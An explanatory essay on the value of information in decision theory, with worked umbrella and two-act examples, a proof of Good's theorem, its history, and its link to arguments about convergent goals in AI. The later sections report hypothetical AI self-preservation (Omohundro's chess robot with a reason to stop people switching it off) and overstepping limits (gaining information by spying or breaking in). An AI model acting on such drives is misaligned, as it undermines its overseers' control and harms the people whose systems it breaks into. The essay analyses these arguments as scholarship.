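# The instrumental value of information for capable goal-directed agents

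## Goals, beliefs and why an agent might want to know something

Information has instrumental value when it helps someone get something else they want. A traveller checks a timetable to catch a train, and a doctor orders a blood test to choose a treatment. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, provides a way to calculate this value. The same reasoning seems to apply to any system that pursues goals, whatever those goals are, and some philosophers have used it to predict that very capable AI systems would value many kinds of information.

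### A walk and an umbrella

A simple case comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Someone is planning a long walk and has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. She would rather not carry it on a dry day, but would rather carry it than get wet. She thinks rain is somewhat more likely than not. The numbers in the table measure how good each result would be for her.

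| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 (wet) | 10 (dry, unencumbered) | 4 |

The last column gives the expected utility of each act, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where U(o) is the value of outcome o and P_A(o) is its probability if she does A. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather, so she should take it.

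Now suppose she learns, before she goes out, that the day will stay dry. Leaving the umbrella now scores 10 and taking it still scores 5, so she should change her plan and leave it. If she had learned instead that it would rain, the news would not have changed her choice, because she was already going to take the umbrella.

She cannot know in advance which forecast she will hear, but she can work out what a perfectly reliable one would be worth. There is a 0.6 probability that she will hear "rain", take the umbrella and score 5, and a 0.4 probability that she will hear "dry", leave it and score 10. Her expected score is therefore 7, compared with 5 without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 2. More generally, Nick Bostrom defines the value of information as the expected value of the best decisions made with it minus that of the best decisions made without it. He notes in *The Superintelligent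 Will* (2012) that information that will never affect any decision has no value on this measure. Under some idealised assumptions, the value also cannot be negative, and the proof is short.

### Agents, goals and credences

The walker is an agent, a system that chooses actions based on its beliefs to reach its goals. Computer scientists often use the word more broadly. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites the classical definition, on which an agent is anything that can perceive its environment and intervene in it. A thermostat meets that definition, though it is a stretch to say it has beliefs about the future.

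A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. For the walker it might be a comfortable afternoon. The umbrella has only instrumental value to her, because she wants it only to stay dry. The same thing can have both kinds of value, as exercise does for people who enjoy it and also want to stay healthy. Writers on ethics often say "intrinsic value" for what is worth having for its own sake, but, as *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) explains, "intrinsic" can also mean that a thing's value depends only on its internal properties.

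Final goals need not be selfish, or even sensible. An agent can prefer giving money away to spending it on dinners. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Saying that this machine "wants" a better sieve does not imply that it feels any longing. Bostrom illustrates the point with tax returns. Filing one serves many human purposes because it averts trouble, yet nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it.

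Utility, the quantity in the table, measures how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another as well as the order in which it ranks them. In the encyclopedia entry's second example, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 4, getting wet 2, and walking dry without an umbrella 8. The order is the same as before, but this walker minds getting wet less. Leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it at home. The forecast would help her too, but in her case a forecast of rain, rather than of dry weather, would change her decision. Her average with the forecast is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, a gain of 1.2. The two walkers would act differently without the forecast, but both do better on average with it.

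The probabilities in these sums are credences, the probabilities an agent gives to claims. Someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences in a full set of rival possibilities must add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes how an agent updates its credences when evidence arrives. The agent lowers to zero its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they again add up to 1.

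Suppose the first walker has no forecast but can look out of the window. Her 0.6 credence in rain combines 0.5 for a cloudy morning followed by rain and 0.1 for a clear morning followed by rain. Her 0.4 credence in a dry day combines 0.1 for a cloudy morning and 0.3 for a clear one. She looks and sees a clear sky. She sets the two cloudy possibilities to zero and divides the remaining 0.1 and 0.3 by their sum, 0.4, which gives her a credence of 0.25 in rain and 0.75 in a dry day. Leaving the umbrella scores 7.5, and she should leave it. Evidence can be worth having even when it leaves an agent well short of certainty, provided that it moves her credences far enough to change her choice.

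These rules do not say what the walker's credences should have been before she looked. Supporters of this way of updating are called Bayesians. Some of them accept any consistent starting credences, while others also require, for instance, that those credences be free of bias. Either way, the value of a fact to an agent depends on what the agent already believes. A walker who felt certain of rain would be right, given her beliefs, to see no point in a forecast.

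The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an article on rivals to expected utility theory, describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends. The rivals grew out of four difficulties: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, probabilities too vague to be single numbers, and aversion to risk. When the theory is used to predict what people will do, rather than to judge what they should do, it also gets many real choices wrong. An argument that an agent would gain from knowing something therefore does not show that it will try to find out.

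### Wanting to know and thinking better

Saying that an agent "values knowledge" can mean three different things. For example, a historian may want to know the date of an old letter even if nothing else depends on the answer. Knowing the date is then a final goal for her, and this attitude is usually called curiosity. The executor of a will may want the same date because a later letter would change who inherits. His interest is instrumental, and he would lose it if both heirs withdrew. A lawyer may already have the letter and a receipt that fixes its date, but not have connected the two. She can work out the date by thinking about the documents she has, without finding a new one.

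Arguments about AI can easily confuse valuing knowledge for its usefulness with valuing it for its own sake, but Bostrom keeps the two apart. He expects many kinds of intelligent agent to seek better reasoning because it leads to better decisions, and to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. He does not assume that they would value knowledge for its own sake, so he sees no general reason to expect them to seek knowledge that is of no use to them. For example, the sand-counting machine may have no reason to learn the history of Boracay.

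Some failures of reasoning don't come from missing facts, so looking things up won't fix them. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, which add up to more than 1. If she bets as she believes, she will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses $5 whatever happens. But Bostrom points out that an agent who never meets a shrewd bookmaker may lose little by having inconsistent credences and save itself some effort.

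The calculations in the umbrella case assume that the agent, unlike real agents, has already drawn every relevant conclusion from its beliefs, so better reasoning would not help it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a small test environment in which files are locked or unlocked and announcements report that a file's lock has switched, without giving its new state. An agent that knows a file began locked and has since read of two switches has enough information to conclude that the file is locked again, but it can still fail to work this out. Researchers can measure an AI agent's reasoning and information gathering separately. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a study of agents that browse the web, measures the length of the reasoning an agent writes at each step and how often it uses a search engine.

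### Language-model agents and what they know

Most current AI agents are built on a language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can be based on people's preferences or, for mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct.

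A model by itself only produces text. It becomes a language-model agent when a surrounding program, the harness, acts on that text. The model writes a request in a fixed format, perhaps to search the web, open a file or run some code. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, the text the model receives as input, and the model then writes its next request. Gunsilius and colleagues quote a definition of such an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent asked to find out why a program crashes might open the error log, search the code for the function named there, change a line and run the program again.

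A user usually gives the goal in ordinary language, and post-training shapes how the model tends to work. It is unclear whether the two together amount to a final goal in the decision theorist's sense. Nobody has a table of a language model's preferences like the one that listed the walker's.

An agent of this kind can learn something in training, which stores the knowledge in its weights, or find it out during the task. The weights usually stay fixed while the model is in use, although *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes experimental models that update their own. With fixed weights, nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless the harness stores notes and puts them back into the context. Training also stops at a certain date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so the model has to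 look up what happened over that summer or hear it from someone else.

An agent may or may not choose to receive information from someone else. Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, distinguish material that the harness inserts into the context automatically from material that enters only if the agent decides to read it. A passage from the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), illustrates both. The model is told that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026 and restored it on July 1, that it knows of these events "only from this notice", and that it should check for newer information when it can search.

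Testers can isolate what a model learned in training by taking away its search tool. Anthropic (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, asking it factual questions on 41 subjects. In ordinary use, the agent has to judge when its own knowledge is enough. *KbSD* (2026), a training method for search agents, sorts questions by whether the model's internal knowledge is reliable and whether a search finds enough support. The agent should combine the two sources when both are good, rely on the better one when only one is good, and decline to answer when neither is.

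The value-of-information argument applies only to information that an agent chooses to look for. A model may know a good deal about the company that built it because its training data included web pages about the company. That knowledge may affect what the model does later, but it is not evidence that the model would have looked for it.

### Who gains from knowing, and from knowing what

One question is whether agents with very different final goals would all gain from knowledge. The two walkers did, but they differed only in how much they minded the rain. Final goals can differ far more than that, and a tide table for Boracay is useful to a machine that counts sand but not to one that calculates the digits of pi. Bostrom claims that agents will "tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information", as part of a wider thesis about convergent instrumental goals, which are useful for a wide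 range of final goals. The umbrella case can't settle how wide that range is, or the second question, which is what an agent's situation has to be like for information to be useful to it.

The other question is which knowledge such agents would seek first. The sand machine and the pi machine both run on computers that need electricity, and both stop working if somebody switches them off. Facts about the power supply, or about the person who can switch them off, could therefore be relevant to both machines' goals, though each might still study only its own subject.

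## Why free information never lowers expected utility

In the umbrella case, a perfect forecast raised the walker's expected score from 5 to 7. A poorer forecast would have raised it by less, but no free forecast could have lowered it. Free information never lowers expected utility in any decision that meets a few conditions. Philosophers often call this result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, although he was not the first to prove it.

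### Two states, two acts and three sources

Suppose an agent must choose between two acts without knowing which of two states the world is in. It has a credence of 0.6 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. Act A yields 100 units of utility in state 1 and none in state 2, while act B yields 50 in either state. Act A has an expected utility of 60 and act B has 50, so without more information the agent should choose A.

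Now suppose the agent learns the state before it chooses. It will take A in state 1 and get 100, and take B in state 2 and get 50. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, so perfect information is worth 20. The whole gain comes from state 2, where the agent now gets 50 instead of nothing, since it would have taken A in state 1 anyway.

Most sources are less reliable than that. Suppose a test points to the right state 80% of the time, whichever state holds. It points to state 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The agent's credence in state 1 then rises to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86, and A has an expected utility of about 86. The test points to state 2 with probability 0.44. The agent's credence in state 1 then falls to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, so A is worth only about 27 and the agent should switch to B, which is worth 50. Averaged over the two results, the agent's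 expected utility is 48 + 22 = 70, and the test is worth 10.

A test that is right 55% of the time either raises the agent's credence in state 1 to about 0.65 or lowers it to about 0.55. A is then worth about 65 or 55, both more than 50. The agent will take A whatever the result, so its expected utility stays at 60 and the test is worth nothing to it.

### The formula and the proof

Write P(s) for the agent's credence in state s, P(s | e) for its credence in s after it learns result e, and U(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s. The symbol maxₐ means the highest value that any available act can reach. If the agent chooses blind, its expected utility is

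V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).

If it learns the result first and then chooses, its expected utility is

V₁ = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s).

The value of information is V₁ − V₀.

To prove that this is never negative, start with the act that is best to choose blind, and call it a*. In the example it is A. Imagine an agent that takes the test, pays no attention to the result and does a* regardless. Its expected utility is V₀, exactly as if there had been no test. The reason is that the credences it might end up with average out to the credences it has now: Σₑ P(e) P(s | e) = P(s). With the 80% test, the agent's credence in state 1 goes to about 0.86 with probability 0.56 and to about 0.27 with probability 0.44, and the average is 0.6, where it started. Therefore

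Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) U(a*, s) = Σₛ P(s) U(a*, s) = V₀.

Now let the agent use the result. After each one, it takes the act that is best by its new credences. That may be a* or it may be something better, but it can't be anything worse, because a* is still available:

maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a*, s).

This inequality holds for every result, so it also holds for the average over results. The left-hand sides average to V₁ and the right-hand sides to V₀, so V₁ is at least as large as V₀.

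Good's own version, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), depends on the order of two operations. For each of the three sources, the table lists the probability of each result multiplied by each act's expected utility after that result.

| Source | Result | Probability | Act A | Act B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 1 | 0.60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
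| Perfect information | 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 80% test | 1 | 0.56 | 48 | 28 | 48 |
| 80% test | 2 | 0.44 | 12 | 22 | 22 |
| 55% test | 1 | 0.51 | 33 | 25.5 | 33 |
| 55% test | 2 | 0.49 | 27 | 24.5 | 27 |

An agent that chooses without information has to pick one column for all the rows, so it picks the one with the larger total. For every source, the entries for A add up to 60 and those for B to 50, so the agent picks A and expects 60. An informed agent can pick the larger entry in each row, and these add up to 80, 70 or 60, depending on the source. Picking row by row can never give a smaller total than picking one column for all the rows.

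Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published 1954), reaches the same conclusion by noting that a person is free to ignore an observation. He has the agent choose a plan that assigns an act to each possible result. The 80% test allows four plans: always take A (60), always take B (50), follow the test (70), or do the opposite (40). These include both choices the agent could make without the test, so the best plan can't score below the better of them.

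In Savage's own example, a shopper decides whether to buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes, which may be poor, fair or excellent. With no further information, he should buy one pound, for an expected utility of 1. If he can first gather one of five impressions of the grapes, perhaps by eating a few, he has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible plans for how much to buy after each impression. The best plan is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the impression improves, which raises his expected utility to about 1.26. If he could observe the quality directly, his expected utility would be 2, and he would never buy two pounds, because that amount is only a hedge for when he suspects the grapes are excellent but isn't sure.

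The proof works for any utilities, so it applies to agents with very different final goals. However, Pettigrew (2024) argues in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that while accepting free evidence is always rational, it is rationally required only of someone who thinks the evidence might make their original choice look like a mistake. The agent with the 55% test can therefore rationally skip it.

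### Better on average, not every time

An informed agent can still end up worse off than an ignorant one. With probability 0.12, state 1 holds but the 80% test points to state 2, so the agent takes B and gets 50 instead of the 100 it would have had without the test. With probability 0.32, state 2 holds and the test detects it, so the agent gets 50 instead of nothing. The first case lowers the agent's expected payoff by 6 and the second raises it by 16, which leaves the net gain of 10.

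Even wholly true information can do this kind of harm. Pettigrew's example is someone who thinks that sunshine, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sunshine, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so she plans to stay in. She then learns, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so she goes, finds that it is windy, and gets 6 instead of 8. It was still reasonable of her to find out about the rain, because before she knew the answer, she could expect (2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × 8, or about 9.3, from asking and then choosing, compared with 8 from staying in without asking.

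The theorem is therefore about the expected utility the agent calculates from its own credences before it learns anything. If those credences are badly wrong, information that looks helpful may hurt on average. Suppose the agent is mistaken about the test, which is right only 20% of the time. An agent that followed it would average 40, less than it would get by choosing without the test.

Pettigrew also shows that the agent would approve of its decision to look, whatever it learned. After result 1, it takes A, as it would have done anyway. After result 2, it takes B for 50 and judges that A would have been worth only 27, so it approves of having taken the test. Under Savage's "sure-thing principle", someone who would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to a question should also prefer it before knowing the answer. Expected utility theory satisfies this principle, so an agent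 that would approve of having looked in either case should want to look.

### When information is worth more than nothing

The value of information is the expected amount by which the best act after learning the result beats a*, the act the agent would have chosen without the information. Each comparison uses the agent's credences after that result. The difference is never negative, so information has positive value exactly when the agent gives a positive probability to a result after which a* is no longer among the best acts.

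For the agent in the example, a test that is right with probability q, where q is at least a half, is worth 50q − 30, or zero if that is negative. The 80% test is therefore worth 10, and the 55% test is worth nothing. Accuracy adds no value until it passes 60%, after which each percentage point adds half a unit. A test that is right only 20% of the time is also worth 10 if the agent knows how inaccurate it is, because the agent can reverse the result.

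At exactly 60%, result 2 leaves the agent with a credence of 0.5 in each state, and A and B tie at 50. A alone is best after result 1, so the agent can take A after either result and lose nothing, which means the test adds nothing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the gain as strictly positive unless the set of best acts is the same after every result. That claim is slightly too broad, because here the set differs between results and the gain is still zero.

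The value of information also depends on the agent's initial credence. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in state 1 gains nothing from the 80% test, because even result 2 only lowers its credence to about 0.69, and A is still the better choice. Perfect information would be worth only 5 to this agent. For an agent that starts at 0.5, and so is indifferent between A and B, the same test is worth 15 and perfect information is worth 25. If B yielded nothing in either state, A would be at least as good in both, and no agent could gain anything from learning the state.

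Facts that are worthless individually, because none alone could change the decision, can still be valuable together. If the agent runs three independent 55% tests and all three give result 2, its credence in state 1 drops to about 0.45 and it should switch to B. This happens with a probability of about 0.12, which makes the three tests together worth about 0.6. Two such tests are not enough, because two results in favour of state 2 leave the agent's credence in state 1 just above 0.5.

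Frank Ramsey illustrated the theorem with a curve in his posthumously published note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). The curve plots the best expected utility the agent can reach against its credence. In the two-act example, the curve is flat at 50 until the credence in state 1 reaches 0.5, because B is the best act up to that point. It then rises in a straight line to 100. A test with two possible results would move the agent from its present credence to one of two new ones. The agent's expected utility with the test is the height, at its present credence, of the straight line joining the points on the curve for those two new credences. The curve is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, so the line never passes below it. The gap between the line and the curve at the present credence is the value of the test.

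With the 80% test, the line runs from a credence of 0.27 to 0.86. It passes over the bend in the curve and is 10 units above the curve at 0.6. With the 55% test, both points lie on the rising stretch, so the line and the curve coincide. Savage calls this kind of observation irrelevant to the decision. He reserves "utterly irrelevant" for an observation that would not change the agent's credences at all, such as an unrelated coin toss.

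Ramsey's own curve has no straight stretches because he assumed that the agent could adjust its act by any small amount, as a driver can adjust her speed, and that the best setting changed with its credence. Any evidence that moves the credence then has some value, because it calls for at least a small adjustment. So an agent with finely graded options can use weak evidence that would be worthless to an agent with only two options.

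### What to pay for a test

If the test has a price, the agent subtracts it from the test's value, so it should buy the 80% test only if the price is below 10. At a price of 12, it would expect 58 with the test and 60 without. If several tests are on offer, Savage's rule is to take the one with the highest expected utility after its cost, counting "no test" as an option. A less accurate test can be the better purchase. For example, an 80% test priced at 4 leaves the agent with 66, while perfect information priced at 15 leaves it with 65.

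Savage counts trouble, and even the risk to someone's life, as costs, as well as money. A cost can also be negative, as when a cook enjoys tasting the broth. Savage admits that subtracting the cost from expected utility is usually an approximation when the cost is in money. The same fee can matter more to someone who ends up with little than to someone who ends up with a lot, so it does not lower the utility of every outcome equally.

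No test of which state holds can be worth more to the agent in the example than perfect information, which is worth 20. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, made this upper limit central to *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and asked what the offer would be worth. He compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine against which engineers measure real ones.

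His example is a company bidding for a contract, which it wins if it bids below its rivals. Its cost of doing the work is between 0 and 1 and the lowest rival bid is between 0 and 2. The two are independent, and every value in each range is equally likely. Without more information, the company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Learning its own cost exactly would add just 1/96, so hiring accountants to estimate it is worthwhile only if they charge considerably less than that. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit.

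The range for the rival bid is only twice as wide as the range for the company's cost, yet knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Howard explains the difference by what the company can do with each fact. If it knows the rival bid, it can choose whether to win the contract, and can win by bidding just under that amount. Knowing its own cost only keeps it from bidding for work that would lose money. The two facts together are worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

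Howard argued against attempts to use Claude Shannon's information theory to value information. Shannon's measure of the information in a message depends only on probabilities. If someone is as likely to lose everything on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same amount of information. The value of information also depends on the stakes. Multiplying every payoff in the two-act example by 1,000 raises the value of perfect information from 20 to 20,000 without changing the agent's uncertainty. The 55% test shifts the agent's credence, so it carries a little information in Shannon's sense, but it has no value.

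### Five versions in four decades

The theorem answers a question that John Maynard Keynes, as Torsell recounts, found "highly perplexing". In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes asked whether someone choosing between two equal probabilities should prefer to act on the one that rests on more evidence. Ramsey answered the question in the 1920s in a two-page manuscript that he never published. The word "weight" in its title alludes to Keynes's book. Skyrms found the manuscript among Ramsey's papers in 1986, and a journal published it in 1990.

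Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published the first proof in the journal *Mind* in January 1931. Her paper asks why people prefer probabilities based on more data. She imagines someone who bets many times on the same kind of event, knowing either only a general description of each case or a more specific one as well. For example, someone betting on whether a face-down playing card is a court card might see a mark on its back and know how many of the marked cards are court cards. Hosiasson showed that the bettor's total expected gains are at least as large with the more specific descriptions. She acknowledges the influence of Ramsey's *Truth and Probability*, which she probably read before its publication, while spending the previous academic year at Cambridge.

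Torsell points out that Hosiasson's proof covers only this one kind of betting problem. It also includes assumptions about how often each description turns up, which he thinks are unnecessary. But Pettigrew traces the definition of the value of evidence that later writers used back to her paper. He also attributes to her the broader result that if one source of information always reveals at least as much as another, it is worth at least as much.

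Savage proved a version of the theorem independently in 1954, within a general theory of rational choice. Good's three-page note of 1967 became the standard reference for philosophers. He was replying to A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why someone betting on a horse should use all of her evidence. The probability that the horse will win given one fact is as correct as its probability given twenty facts, since each is the right probability for its evidence. Good answered that using more evidence never lowers the bettor's expected utility if doing so is free. He also considered the objection that this explains only why she should gather new evidence, not why she should use the evidence she already has. He replied that consulting one's own records is itself an observation, so the same proof applies.

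Howard's paper came out the year before Good's and had a different readership. Howard was one of the founders of decision analysis, the practice of applying formal methods to important decisions in business and government. He treated the value of information as a figure to compute before commissioning a study or setting up a laboratory.

### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem also covers evidence less tidy than a test with two results, such as a glimpse in poor light, which can shift a person's credences without teaching her any fact she could put into words. Skyrms, building on work by Paul Graves, shows that the theorem still holds if the agent trusts its later credences. For example, if it learned now that it would later have a credence of 0.27 in state 1, it would adopt 0.27 at once. The agent's present credences are then the average of the ones it might come to have, and the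 proof requires nothing else of the evidence. The same reasoning covers an agent that learns only by thinking, as long as the thinking is free and the agent does not expect it to be biased.

The other five conditions are harder to drop. If one of them fails, an agent can be better off without the information.

1. The information costs nothing. Time, effort and distress count as costs. Savage's example is a patient who would rather not find out whether his illness is fatal, because the knowledge would spoil the time he has left.
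2. The agent has the same options after it learns as it had before, and it does go on to choose. Skyrms points out that an agent with an endless supply of free information, and a rule of always taking more, would never act.
3. Learning changes nothing except what the agent knows. It leaves the state of the world, the payoffs and other people's behaviour as they were. Striking a match to check that it is dry breaks this condition.
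4. The agent will update its credences properly on whatever it learns, and it knows this in advance. The possible results must also cover every case without overlapping, so that the agent learns exactly one of them and what it learns is true.
5. The agent will then choose the act with the highest expected utility, and it knows this in advance too. "Expected utility" here has Savage's meaning, on which the choice of an act does not alter the agent's credences about the state of the world. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the state, the theorem can fail.

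## Does the result hold for agents with almost any goal?

Good's theorem applies to agents with any final goal, but it allows the gain from information to be zero. It therefore leaves open how many agents would benefit from a particular fact, and how many would make any effort to learn it. Some writers on AI make the stronger claim that capable agents would seek information whatever their final goals.

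### The chess robot and the convergence thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm, because almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to do certain other things. He called the tendencies to do these things "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone designs the system to counteract them.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his March 2008 talk on the paper, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. More space, time, energy and matter would help it, as they would help with almost any goal. Omohundro did not list information among these resources, but he expected nearly every such system to study itself. A change to its own software could improve its performance for the rest of its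 existence or turn it against its present goals, so it needs to understand its own workings before it alters them.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists information as a resource. Omohundro expects systems to acquire it "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". He includes breaking in because the utility function of the robot in his example counts only chess games, so it gives no weight to the harm a break-in does.

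Bostrom developed the idea into his thesis about convergent instrumental goals. Achieving one of these would make an agent more likely to succeed at many final goals in many situations, so Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis is one of his three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine would do. The other two use its designers' intentions or, if someone copied the machine from a human brain, that person's motives. The thesis would be useful when we know neither. Bostrom thinks almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we could infer little about a machine's final goals from knowing that it is very intelligent.

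Bostrom qualifies his claim that agents will tend to value many kinds of information. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, beyond knowing that the expert is reliable. A patient with a good doctor, for example, does not need to study medicine. Learning also takes time and effort, and storing and processing knowledge takes resources, so an agent may prefer to know less. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may even have a final goal of not knowing certain facts.

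When there are no such drawbacks, even a very modest goal can lead to endless inquiry. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can repeatedly check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but a machine that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as no other action would do more for its goal.

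### Random agents and their lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalizes these claims. He focuses on power, which he understands as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, and treats information as one way of gaining it.

He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points in the tree the agent chooses which branch to follow, at others the branch is random with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each point of choice, which may include randomising. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the final outcomes. The situation is worth as much to the agent as the best of these lotteries, so u(t) = max u(l), where l ranges over all the lotteries available in tree t.

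To represent complete ignorance about an agent's final goals, Tarsney imagines a "random agent" that maximises expected utility but whose utilities are drawn at random. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes always gives an equally likely result. It must also give some probability to every region of possible utilities, and none to the agent valuing all outcomes equally, because the agent would then have no goals. If two options tie, the agent picks one at random.

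Suppose some rule ranks situations, for instance by how much power they give. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence by what a random agent does when it must choose between a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked situation.

| Grade | Probability that a random agent chooses the higher-ranked situation |
|---|---|
| Weak | At least one half |
| Strict | More than one half |
| Absolute | 1 |

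The figure must hold for every draw that meets his conditions.

His Proposition 1 compares two situations, one of which offers all the lotteries of the other. The random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, and strictly more likely if the larger set contains anything extra. No agent can do worse with the larger set, because it includes the best lottery from the smaller set. Some agents will do better, because for any lottery outside the smaller set, there are utilities that make it better than everything inside, and the random agent has some chance of having those utilities. The remaining agents are indifferent and choose each set half the time, so the overall probability of choosing the larger set is more than one half.

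Proposition 2 gives absolute convergence, but it requires the smaller set to lie entirely in the interior of the larger one. The agent can then adjust any lottery it had before slightly in every direction, so it can take its old favourite and shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every agent therefore gains, unless it values all outcomes equally.

A machine built to produce whichever of three outcomes its owner selects would fit this description. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise produces one of the other two at random, and that extra electricity would raise the success rate to 80%. Any owner who prefers some outcomes to others is better off with the electricity. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can work like this, though he admits the comparison is highly idealised, since few real resources help with every possible end.

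The guarantee for free information is weaker. As in Good's proof, the agent can always ignore what it learns, so every lottery available without the information is still available with it.

So free information never shrinks the set of lotteries, but it doesn't always enlarge it. The result of an unrelated coin toss adds nothing, because the agent could already randomise. The 55% test described earlier does enlarge the set. It was worth nothing to the agent in that example, who valued the certain result of act B at 50, but an agent who valued that result at 60 would gain 2.4 from it.

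Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which is a substantive assumption. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to maximise it, because anything else leaves them open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better by their own standards. A system that can inspect itself would want to remove such faults. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments. He adopts expected utility as the standard account of how to choose means well, and it places no limits on the agent's ends.

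### Two doors and a map

An agent stands in front of two unmarked doors. One leads to outcome 1 and the other to outcome 2, and the agent thinks both arrangements are equally likely. It can also stay where it is, which gives outcome 3. A free map shows where each door leads.

Without the map, the agent can have outcome 3 for certain, an even chance of outcomes 1 and 2, or some mixture of these. With the map, it can have any of the three outcomes for certain or any lottery over them. Not every agent gains from this complete control over the outcomes, which Tarsney calls absolute power.

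Suppose each outcome's utility is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Tarsney mentions that this assumption would allow exact calculations, but he leaves them to future research. Here are four agents that might result.

| Agent | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Best without map | Best with map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 (open a door) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
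| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 (stay) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.65 (open a door) | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 (stay) | 0.9 | 0 |

Agent Z likes outcome 3 best and can get it without the map, so it is indifferent to having the map. One third of agents are like Z, since each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. The other two thirds like outcome 1 or outcome 2 best, and they all gain from the map because it turns an even chance of their favourite into a certainty. If the indifferent third toss a coin to decide, a randomly chosen agent takes the map with probability 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6, so most agents take it, but not all.

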